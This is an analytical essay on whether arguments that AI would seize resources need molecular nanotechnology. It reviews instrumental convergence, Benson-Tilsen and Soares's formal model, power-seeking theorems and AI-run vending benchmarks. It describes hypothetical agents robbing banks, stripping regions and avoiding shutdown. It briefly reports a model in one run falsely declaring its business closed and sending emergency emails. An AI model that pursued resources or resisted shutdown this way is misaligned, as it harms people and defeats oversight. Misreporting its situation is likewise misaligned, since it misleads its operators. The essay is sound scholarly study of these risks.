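# Do arguments that AI would seize resources need nanotechnology?

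## The original argument and what it assumes about matter

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals, the things they pursue for their own sake, would find many of the same means useful. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips both need electricity and computers, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off. Philosophers and AI researchers use the claim to predict what an advanced AI might do when nobody knows exactly what its goals are. The prediction at issue here is that more energy, material and computing power would help an AI achieve whatever it wants. People own or depend on much of what it could reach.

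The argument needs only an indifferent agent, one whose goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. The agent doesn't have to be malicious. What it could do with the matter around it is a separate question, and people who retell the argument often assume an answer without noticing. They treat a mountain, a power station and a human body as interchangeable raw material that the AI could turn into whatever it wants, which no existing technology can do.

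### The chess robot

The usual starting point is *The Basic AI Drives*, a short paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). It argues that any sufficiently powerful system with goals would develop certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection and resource acquisition. Omohundro's brief case for resource acquisition is that all computation and physical action use up space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), and "[a]lmost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, takes that sentence as its central example. The last step is that nothing in a typical goal counts against hurting whoever has the resources now. Omohundro (2009) made this step explicit in *AGI-08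 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation.

Omohundro's running example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. In a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot wants computing power to run its search and money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If others hold the resources, its options range from trade to theft to murder.

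None of this requires exotic manufacturing. A robot that robs banks relies on other people to accept the money. Fine control over matter does appear in Omohundro's work, but as a result of an efficiency drive. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists atomically precise structures among that drive's results, alongside data compression. The system would eventually build such structures with the resources it has. The reason for acquiring more resources comes earlier in the argument and does not depend on these structures.

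### "Made out of atoms"

The best-known line in this literature comes from a chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, contributed to the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People mostly quote the line alone, but it belongs to a passage about molecular nanotechnology. Just before it, Yudkowsky writes that an AI with this technology could repattern all the matter in the solar system.

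Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery, which does not yet exist, for building objects atom by atom from common materials. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, associates the idea with Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that bond atoms into stable patterns and could make almost anything the laws of nature allow. The Foresight Institute describes a more technical version, in which machines working in a vacuum would add a few atoms at a time to a workpiece by positioning reactive molecular fragments to within less than a nanometre. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, caution that this kind of manufacturing may not be feasible. Defenders cite the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build things. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*,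 an online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It site to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still makes this argument. The ribosome is good evidence that remarkable molecular machines are possible, but much weaker evidence that they could make anything out of anything. Drexler's own proposal explicitly excludes a "universal assembler" able to make every possible object, according to notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015).

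In Yudkowsky's argument, nanotechnology lets the AI convert matter to other uses and act quickly. He sketched a route by which an AI that had learned to solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, might have working nanotechnology in about a week, and he acknowledged that he had imagined the whole scenario. He chose nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of identical parts from which the machinery could copy itself. The AI's underlying need is for "rapid infrastructure", some means of acting on the physical world quickly and at large scale. Nanotechnology is his candidate for this, which leaves room for another technology to fill the role.

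One version of the argument from two years later leaves out the atoms. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argue that human survival requires scarce resources for which AIs may have other uses. Their example is an AI that harvests all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and the equipment they mention is data networks and autonomous robots. The atoms return in a later exchange reproduced by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016). As Caplan quotes him, Yudkowsky says that leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost to a paperclip maker, meaning a gain it passes up. This claim is more careful than the famous line and easier to test, because an opportunity cost is a quantity. If the atoms in a person are worth little after subtracting the resources needed to process them, the gain is small and may be nothing.

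### Bostrom's qualification

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such values, and the last is resource acquisition.

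His paper presents nanotechnology as something an AI would want. He writes that an AI with no serious rivals would have reason to perfect its technology, and that molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable" method of manufacture would serve a very wide range of goals. He relies on this result only later, when he discusses resources. A resource's value depends on how an agent can use it, which depends on the available technology. "With mature technology", an agent could process space, time, matter and free energy to serve almost any goal. If it also had self-replicating spacecraft, it would need to build and launch only one successful probe to obtain distant resources, so even slight benefits would justify unlimited expansion. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring material to check repeatedly that it had made 32, provided that acquiring it required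 no relevant sacrifice and the agent had no better action available.

In a passage that popular accounts tend to leave out, Bostrom then says that agents without the technology to acquire resources inexpensively, or to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, "may often find it not cost-effective" to spend anything on getting more. He adds that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power.

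This concession by Bostrom, the thesis's best-known defender, makes unlimited resource acquisition conditional on "inexpensive" conversion, but not all acquisition. He writes "may often", and a few paragraphs earlier he observes that human beings, whose conversion technology is mediocre, usually seek far more than they need to live on. He thinks a good part of that is about status, which an AI might not care for, but people also build mines and power stations because these repay the outlay. Since conversion can be more or less inexpensive, an agent with middling technology would presumably gather the resources worth converting and leave the rest.

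Arbital also cautions that agents won't necessarily choose a strategy just because it would help with most goals, since a better one may be available. Paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but so will a $400 ticket. Arbital applies the same test to people, and argues that an AI maximising paperclips would probably reject trade and property rights if it could make 10<sup>55</sup> paperclips by absorbing all reachable matter and no plan that respected those rights came close. The comparison is sound if the number is right, but the number assumes that the AI can turn all reachable matter into paperclips, which is the assumption in dispute.

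### Three claims about a bridge

The claim that resources are useful for almost any goal may mean one of three things. The example of a steel road bridge illustrates how much they differ.

A resource has **broad usefulness** if it helps with many different goals, whether or not anyone can turn it into other resources. The bridge is broadly useful as it stands, because it can carry wire to a paperclip factory or server racks to a machine that calculates pi. Broad usefulness can also protect an object, since an agent that needs the bridge has a reason to maintain it.

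Fungibility is the degree to which one resource can replace another. **Graded fungibility** is the assumption that resources can replace one another to a degree, with loss, cost and delay. For example, a wrecking crew can cut up a bridge and sell it as scrap, which a furnace can turn into rails. Engineers can also take the bridge apart and rebuild it over another river, at a cost.

**Universal fungibility** is the strong assumption that an agent can turn any matter into anything useful with negligible effort. Under this assumption, a steel bridge is as good as a stack of processors. But steel is nearly all iron, a processor is mostly silicon, and rearranging atoms, however precisely, does not change one element into another. Even working molecular nanotechnology would therefore fall short of universal fungibility. The bridge's owner could sell the scrap and buy processors, but only in a market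 with willing sellers.

Omohundro's chess robot example assumes only that resources are useful for many goals. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that rearranges the solar system to suit its goals assumes that matter is almost universally fungible. Most resources in the real economy fall between these two cases, and three quantities describe how convertible they are. Conversion yield is the fraction of a resource's value that remains after an agent converts it to a new use. Conversion cost is what the agent must spend to convert it, and conversion delay is how long the conversion takes.

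Some invented figures show how these interact. Suppose the bridge is worth $100 million to the towns on either side and $5 million as scrap, a yield of 5 per cent. Demolition costs $3 million, payable at the start, and the scrap money arrives two years later. No town council would agree to this. An indifferent agent with no use for the crossing sees a different sum, because the $95 million of lost value falls on other people. With *V* for the value in the old use, *y* for the yield, *c* for the cost, *t* for the delay in years and *r* for the yearly return the agent could earn on other projects, demolition pays if

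*yV* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> > *c*.

If the agent can earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, $5 million in two years' time is worth about $4.1 million today, so the agent takes down the bridge. If it can earn 30 per cent, the same sum is worth slightly less than $3 million today, so it leaves the bridge alone, at least until it runs out of better projects. A low yield therefore gives the towns little protection, because it helps them only if it reduces the proceeds below the agent's own costs, whereas the agent bears cost and delay directly.

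### Should the argument mention nanotechnology at all?

People sympathetic to the argument have disagreed about this before. In 2013 a materials scientist finishing a doctorate posted *For FAI* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this thinking developed ("FAI" stands for "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for people). The poster doubted that intelligence alone was enough to build machines that place atoms at will, and compared the task to building Lego structures by shaking the bin while blindfolded. The poster also argued that a story with both AI and nanotechnology is less probable than one with AI alone, however vivid the extra detail, and that it puts off the physicists whom supporters want to convince. The poster thought the argument didn't need nanotechnology, since a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and killing its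 enemies.

Several commenters agreed. One had always read nanotechnology as one example among a dozen powerful technologies, at least one of which would probably work. Others, including Yudkowsky, replied that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* had already dealt with the physics and that a critic should find the error in it. A commenter who had tried to make a career in the field thought that Drexler had the physics right, but that the engineering effort was much harder to judge and an AI would need longer than Yudkowsky supposed.

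In the most useful exchange, one commenter pointed out that bacteria are self-copying molecular machines and have not torn the Earth apart. The reply described a bus-sized unit closer to a modern mine, with a scoop, a furnace, a 3D printer, a power source and some nanomachinery for the delicate parts, which copies itself once a week. Forty-four weeks of doubling would cover the planet's surface, although the commenter suspected that waste heat would cook everything first. Most of the unit is ordinary heavy equipment, and the short timescale comes from the doubling.

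I think the poster was right about seizing power, but this does not settle the question about matter. An AI that won control by rigging elections would still have only the world's existing mines and factories, and what it could do with them would depend on yield, cost and delay. More recent writing on rapid growth starts from this existing industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts nanotechnology last of three stages, after AI-directed human labour and fully automated robot factories.

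### Five conclusions

The argument as people usually tell it bundles together five conclusions, and each asks something different of matter.

1. **An AI would gather resources.** Broad usefulness looks sufficient here, subject to Bostrom's proviso that gathering has to repay its cost.
2. **It would take them from people.** For this, people must hold something the AI wants, and taking it must beat buying it or looking elsewhere.
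3. **It would ruin human habitat incidentally.** Incidental destruction is harm to people that is a side effect of using resources and not the purpose of the action. It depends on the scale of the AI's industry and on where the industry stands, and a wasteful process might do more damage than a clean one.
4. **It would use human bodies as material.** This is the literal reading of the line about atoms. A body would have to be worth more to the AI than the cost of processing it, although the same elements are available in far greater quantities elsewhere.
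5. **All this would be sudden.** Here the deciding quantities are conversion delay and doubling time, the time in which a growing quantity, such as the stock of robots, becomes twice as large.

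## A formal model: when an indifferent agent strips a region

Researchers have tried hardest to prove the first of these conclusions, that an AI would gather resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put Omohundro's argument into a small mathematical model and derived three theorems. They admit that the theorems are not difficult and that anyone who already agrees with Omohundro will find them trivial. The model is still worth working through because its proofs depend on stated assumptions that a reader can check, and universal fungibility is not one of them.

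### Turbines in a valley

The model divides the universe into regions. Each region is in some state, and at every step the agent chooses an action there, which changes the state according to fixed rules. The agent also divides a set of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has sent there. Actions can use up resources, leave them intact or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

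In this model, a "resource" is almost anything that makes an action possible, including machines and techniques. You can model a smelter by adding an action that turns ore into metal and requires owning a smelter. You can model space travel by making every action in a distant region ineffective until the agent has used the resources the journey requires. Each kind of conversion has to be added separately, so the agent can't turn houses into processors unless someone has included an action that does this.

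Suppose an agent runs a data centre in a desert and wants only to compute digits of pi. It is indifferent to a river valley some distance away, region *h*, where people live. Suppose the agent sends a set of resources *R* into the valley and has a set *R*′ after acting there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the action null if it produces nothing new (*R*′ ⊆ *R*), and say it preserves resources if the agent loses nothing (*R*′ ⊇ *R*).

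A **cheap lunch** is a series of actions in one region that all preserve resources and are not all null. For example, an agent with idle turbines can put them in the river to gain electricity while keeping the turbines. A **free lunch** is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with, such as gathering fuel from the ground. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle. A free lunch is compatible with any plan because it needs no starting resources.

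Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe cheap lunches as actions that eventually return at least the resources they use, such as building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter because it forbids a loss at any step, and making a panel uses energy before the panel has collected any. Treating manufacture and energy recovery as one long step avoids this problem, but then the model leaves out the wait between them.

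### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region *h* and one of its best plans is compatible with some cheap lunch in *h*, then at least one best plan includes a non-null action in *h*. The proof is to add the lunch to the original plan. This takes nothing away from the other regions, and the agent doesn't care what happens in *h*, so the total utility stays the same. But this shows only that the new plan is as good as the original, so the agent in the desert could just as well leave its turbines in storage.

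Theorem 2 breaks the tie by adding a use for what the agent gains. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get outside *h* without any resources from *h*. Suppose there is a plan *b* for the other regions with a better result,

*U*(*b*) > *u*,

and suppose a compatible cheap lunch in *h* supplies the resources that *b* needs, when it needs them. Every best plan then includes a non-null action in *h*. The proof is a comparison: a plan that takes nothing new from *h* can reach at most *u* elsewhere, and taking the lunch and following *b* gives more. If the data centre has servers standing idle for lack of power, electricity from the river means more digits of pi, and the agent will go and get it.

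Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about *h* to some extent. Let Δ*u*<sub>h</sub> be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent gives to any state of *h*. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*<sub>h</sub>.

If the fate of the valley is worth at most 3 points to the agent and the electricity is worth 5, the agent interferes. Mild concern for the people in the valley does not stop it from interfering if the gain elsewhere is large.

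The condition relevant to fungibility is that the lunch must supply what plan *b* needs. The river supplies electricity, which the servers run on, so the agent doesn't have to turn the valley's soil, barns or inhabitants into anything. If the valley had only timber, and timber would not improve any of the agent's plans, Theorem 2 would not apply, however large the forest. The theorems therefore require a net gain in resources useful to the agent, but they hold even when conversions are as partial and specialised as those of ordinary industry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares head this part of their paper "Inexpensive Resources are Consumed", which is close to Bostrom's proviso that resources must be worth what it takes to acquire them.

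The conclusion is also weaker than it may seem, because a non-null action is any action that produces a new resource. Installing one small turbine under a bridge and building a dam that floods the whole valley both count. So does buying power from the villagers, which means the theorems do not settle whether an AI would trade or seize. Benson-Tilsen and Soares go further in their discussion, writing that an agent with no preferences about a region "will strip that region of resources whenever doing so yields net resources". Theorem 2 alone doesn't establish this, because you could reapply it to a second turbine and then a third only while each new turbine still improved something elsewhere.

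### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* symbols, and each symbol is 0, 1 or X. The 0s and 1s are working bits, and X stands for disorder, like ash. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and each region has a weight for how much its 1s count.

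Suppose region *h* has a weight of zero, and the other regions have positive weights and contain at least *m* 0s between them. Every best plan then burns all the bits in *h*, or all but one, because any plan that leaves at least two unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains outside *h*, the agent can burn one of the unburned bits in *h* and use the energy to change that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside *h*, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because there were at least *m* 0s to remove and *h* provided at most *m* − 2 units of energy. It would have done better to burn a bit in *h* instead and, if the bit it saved was a 0, to burn a second bit in *h* and change the 0 into a 1.

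The agent doesn't leave *h* alone even if *h* has a positive weight. It changes bits in *h* into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0 at the end. Which bits it burns can depend on small differences between the weights. People who lived in *h* and were attached to their own pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it in either case.

The Bit Universe rests on much stronger assumptions about conversion than the theorems do. All bits burn equally well, burning one bit allows exactly one change anywhere, and entering a region uses no resources. Together these assumptions come close to universal fungibility, which raises the question of how much of the destruction depends on them.

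### Poor fuel and an entry fee

In the original model, extra resources can never make the agent worse off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the general rule behind this. Suppose an agent has a set of possible plans Π<sub>1</sub>, and new resources enlarge it to Π<sub>2</sub>, which contains all the old plans. Then

sup<sub>Π2</sub> *V* ≥ sup<sub>Π1</sub> *V*,

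where *V* is the expected value of a plan and "sup" is the highest value that the agent can reach or approach. In other words, the best option on a longer list is at least as good as the best option on a shorter one. The rule holds only if the old plans remain available at their old value and the agent pays nothing for the new ones. Even then the two sides may be equal. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response, and all of this has to go into the calculation.

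The following variant of the Bit Universe includes some of these difficulties. It is this report's own, not Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, and the numbers are invented. Burning a bit gives 0.1 units of energy instead of 1. Entering region *h* uses 5 units, which come from the first energy the agent gets there. To keep the sums simple, *h* is the only place with bits to burn, and the agent has no other energy. Changing a bit elsewhere still takes 1 unit.

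If *h* has 100 bits, burning them all gives 10 units. The agent uses five units to enter and the other five to improve 5 bits elsewhere. It ends up better off because it gives no weight to the 100 bits it burned. If entry takes 12 units, the agent stays out, since burning the whole region would leave it 2 units short.

Now suppose entry again takes 5 units, but only 3 useful changes are left elsewhere. The agent needs 8 units and burns 80 bits to get them. It is also indifferent to the remaining 20 bits, so a plan that burns them is as good as one that doesn't. This is the kind of tie that Theorem 1 describes. If there is any penalty for burning a bit, however small, the agent stops at 80.

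More generally, let *y* be the energy from one bit, *c* the cost of entry and *D* the number of useful changes left elsewhere. If the region has enough bits to pay for all of this, the agent burns

(*c* + *D*) / *y*

of them. If it doesn't, the agent burns as many as it can put to use, as long as they cover the entry cost and at least one change. For a region of 100 bits this gives:

| Energy per bit | Entry cost | Useful changes left elsewhere | Bits burned | Bits changed elsewhere |
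|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 80 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows the agent makes the same 3 changes, but with the poorer fuel it burns ten times as many bits. Over a wide range of yields in this example, an agent that wastes more of what it takes has to take more, so people are not necessarily safer if an AI could make only poor use of their land and buildings. A low yield protects the region only when the whole region would not supply the energy needed to enter it, as in the last row. Otherwise, the region is protected if entering it takes too much energy or if the agent runs out of uses for energy.

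It also matters whether the agent spends resources once, to enter the region, or on each bit it burns. The amount spent on entry is the same however much the agent takes, so once inside, it has no reason to stop early. But if burning a bit took more than 0.1 units of energy, the agent would not burn even one.

### Delay

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent judges a plan only by the final state of the universe, so it loses nothing by waiting. A real agent usually has other uses for its resources in the meantime. This report's own test, the one applied to the bridge, accounts for those uses by comparing the resources spent with the present value of the resources returned, given what the agent could gain elsewhere.

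Suppose the region's resources have a full value of 100 units, the yield is 0.3, the delay is five years and conversion uses 10 units at the start. If the agent's other projects return 5 per cent a year, the proceeds are worth 30 / 1.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 23.5, today, and conversion is easily worthwhile. If those projects return 100 per cent a year, doubling annually as a stock of robots might, the proceeds are worth only 30 / 2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.9, and conversion is a waste. Ten units put into robots would grow to 320 in five years, whereas the region would return 30. With these figures, the break-even return is about 25 per cent a year.

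Fast growth elsewhere can therefore protect a region, even though people tend to regard an AI with a rapidly growing industry as the most dangerous kind. The protection is temporary, because no industry can double every year forever, and when the return falls to 5 per cent, the same region becomes worth converting. The protection also depends on the conversion being slow. If it took one year instead of five, the proceeds would be worth 15 today even at a return of 100 per cent, and the agent would go ahead at once. Molecular nanotechnology would therefore make a large difference, because it would reduce the delay and perhaps the cost.

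The test treats the full value of the region's resources as fixed, which may be wrong for an agent whose industry is growing quickly. If the industry runs short of something the region has plenty of, the region's value rises, and the agent may have a reason to convert it sooner.

### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge several simplifications. Their agent always finds the best plan, which would require something close to omniscience. It also stands outside the world it acts on, and the model can include other agents only if the first agent can predict their responses. These assumptions make it hard to say when a real system with limited foresight would begin to behave like the agent in the theorems.

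Another simplification matters more for incidental destruction. Regions in the model affect one another only through the agent's resources, so an agent that never acts in the valley can't harm it. In reality, a factory upstream can poison the river without its owner taking anything from the valley. The model covers harm from taking things, but not from pollution or waste heat that spreads from elsewhere, so a region that would take too many resources to strip might still become uninhabitable.

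### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind slide from a modest claim to an extreme one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
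- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people who want money also want to rule the world.

Thorstad applied this criticism directly to Benson-Tilsen and Soares in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He thinks their theorems are really about trade-offs between values. An AI that cared little enough about people might well sacrifice them for something else, but in his view this is a familiar point about values, and instrumental convergence adds little to it. He also objects that such theorems often concern agents without much moral understanding or motivation, when even existing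 systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments.

For an indifferent agent, the step from the first claim to the second is sound, because the agent has no scruples to weigh against the gain. Theorem 2 shows that it will act if it has a compatible cheap lunch and a good use for the proceeds. But Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone will build such an agent. He doubts that training would produce such extreme goals. To illustrate this, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model can recognise an unstated limit on a goal, but much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do when acting rather than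 answering a question.

The step from the second claim to the third depends partly on how much the region yields, what resources it takes to get them, and how much use the agent has for more. In the altered Bit Universe, the same indifferent agent burns 100 bits, 80 or none, depending on the resources needed to enter and how much there is left to do elsewhere. An agent whose goal leaves it with few uses for more energy may stop early. Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips shows that even a modest goal can create endless demand, but only while further checking doesn't use up anything that matters to the agent.

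### Counting options

Most later theorems belong to a different family, which began with *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). In this paper's model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The paper defines a state's power as the average reward an agent could go on to get from there, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state can expect 1/2, while an agent free to settle in either of two states can expect 2/3, because it can choose the better one.

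Turner and colleagues prove that if one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options after another choice, the first is at least as good for "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that, among the ways of shuffling any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Since a switched-off machine has only one option left, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The proof doesn't involve matter, so the result doesn't need molecular nanotechnology. For the same reason, we can't use it to predict what an agent would do with a forest or a steelworks.

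Thorstad objects to this way of counting. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. Either we have found an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless, or the number of states is weak evidence of what an agent will want. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which is more plausible because the number of states depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

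### Random desires and indifferent ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew only that it was rational and had desires picked at random. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He does not find a general bias towards acquiring resources, and he concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

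Gallow proves that, in a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the two results concern different agents. Gallow's agent has random desires over whole possible worlds, so it almost certainly has some preference about whether the valley keeps its river, and it is as likely to want the river kept as gone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent has no preference about the valley, so any useful resource it can get there is enough to make it prefer stripping the valley.

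A real AI is unlikely to match either description exactly. Developers don't pick its goals at random, and it might give people a small weight instead of none. Theorem 3 helps with this intermediate case because it compares that weight with the gain from taking the resources. If conversion uses and wastes a lot of resources, the gain may be small, and a small concern for people could then outweigh it.

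### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares for relying on specific assumptions about regions and how resources evolve, and looks for a more general result. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. By his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more.

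An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose the more powerful position with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might have this effect, but warns that this is quite idealised.

But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two options in a case with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12 and leaves the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one terrible outcome prefers the first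 option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of getting that outcome instead of about 11 per cent. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

Partial conversion makes such cases more common. If an agent could convert any resource into any other without loss, a larger stock would let it do everything a smaller one would, and we could rank stocks by size. When conversion is lossy, an agent that chooses a copper mine over a forest may give up some things it could have done with the forest. We could still expect it to prefer both to neither if it gave up nothing to get them, but predicting which one it would go after first would be much harder.

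More power for one agent also need not mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he thinks power must be at least partly competitive, but nobody has yet worked out exactly when an agent that seeks power would also want to disempower others.

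Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would want this power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options, he thinks the theory may predict relatively little. An AI might use ordinary technology to gain a great deal of power over people. But near-absolute power in his sense also covers physical outcomes, such as a solar system full of paperclips, which an agent could bring about only if it could turn most matter into paperclips. Assuming that an AI will have this much power therefore means assuming something close to universal fungibility.

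## Money: buying resources instead of converting them

Money is the closest everyday equivalent of a resource that can be turned into anything. A thousand dollars can buy electricity, computing time or gravel, and the buyer can switch between them without physically converting one into another. Omohundro's chess robot already seeks money to buy books and hire tutors. If the rest of the argument also works with money, it doesn't need molecular nanotechnology, because other people convert the resources.

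### The argument with money in place of matter

Step by step, the money version goes like this:

1. Almost any goal takes things that other people sell, such as computing time, labour, energy or land.
2. Money buys those things.
3. An agent with more money can therefore usually do more towards its goal.
4. An indifferent agent has no reason of its own to leave money with people, so it will try to get more whenever the money is worth more to it than the effort and risk of getting it.
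5. Other people can't use what the agent has bought, and if it buys enough, some of them will go without things they need.

None of these steps includes a claim about what matter can be turned into. They leave much open, including whether the agent earns or steals its money and how much it would have to buy before anyone ran short of resources.

Buying doesn't remove the costs of conversion either. The price of a steel beam includes the ore, the furnace and the lorry, and the buyer has to wait while the mill fills the order. The buyer avoids only the need to own a mill or understand how one works. In the terms used for the bridge, money has a conversion yield close to 1 for small purchases and a short conversion delay when the goods are in stock. If the goods haven't been made yet, the delay is as long as the maker needs.

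### What money's exchangeability depends on

Money can buy resources only if their owners will sell. Most owners will sell most things at some price, but their prices differ, and a buyer who wants a lot has to pay more to persuade the reluctant ones. Suppose a valley has 100 plots of land. The most willing owner would take $10,000, the next $11,000, and so on up to $109,000. A buyer who bargains with each owner separately could get the ten cheapest plots for $145,000. All 100 would cost $5.95 million, which is about 41 times the money for ten times the land. If one owner refuses every offer, the buyer can't purchase the whole valley at any price.

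Ownership also has to be enforceable. Buying land is of little use if the seller can take it back, and saving money is of little use if a bank can freeze it. This is a weakness for an AI, which today spends from an account belonging to a person or company that can close it.

A buyer with unlimited funds could outbid other users for existing goods immediately, but could increase the supply only as fast as someone can build more. For example, someone with a trillion dollars could buy this year's entire supply of processors, but couldn't get a second year's supply made by the end of the year.

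Buying resources fails in a war, an embargo or a currency collapse. It would also fail if an AI harmed so many people that shops and factories closed, since its money would then buy nothing. An AI that depends on human sellers therefore has a reason to keep them in business.

### Shops run by AI

Much of the evidence on whether present AI systems can do anything useful with money comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. It puts AI agents in charge of vending machines and shops, first in simulation and later in reality.

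The early results were erratic. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by the company's founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an AI agent ran a simulated vending machine. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't get items into the machine, searched for emergency contacts and emailed formal notice that the business was closing. It later sent another email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

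The second version is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a full simulated year in which the agent has to deal with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned a starting balance of $500 into just over $8,000, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times Opus 4.6's result.

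Scores have risen since then. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The human estimate is only a loose comparison because it assumes a machine without rivals, while Claude Opus 5 was competing with two other AI models for the same customers.

Physical goods are still difficult to manage. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on a simulated network of machines that share a warehouse. Every restocking trip costs money, and customers can't buy goods from the warehouse until someone puts them on a shelf. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

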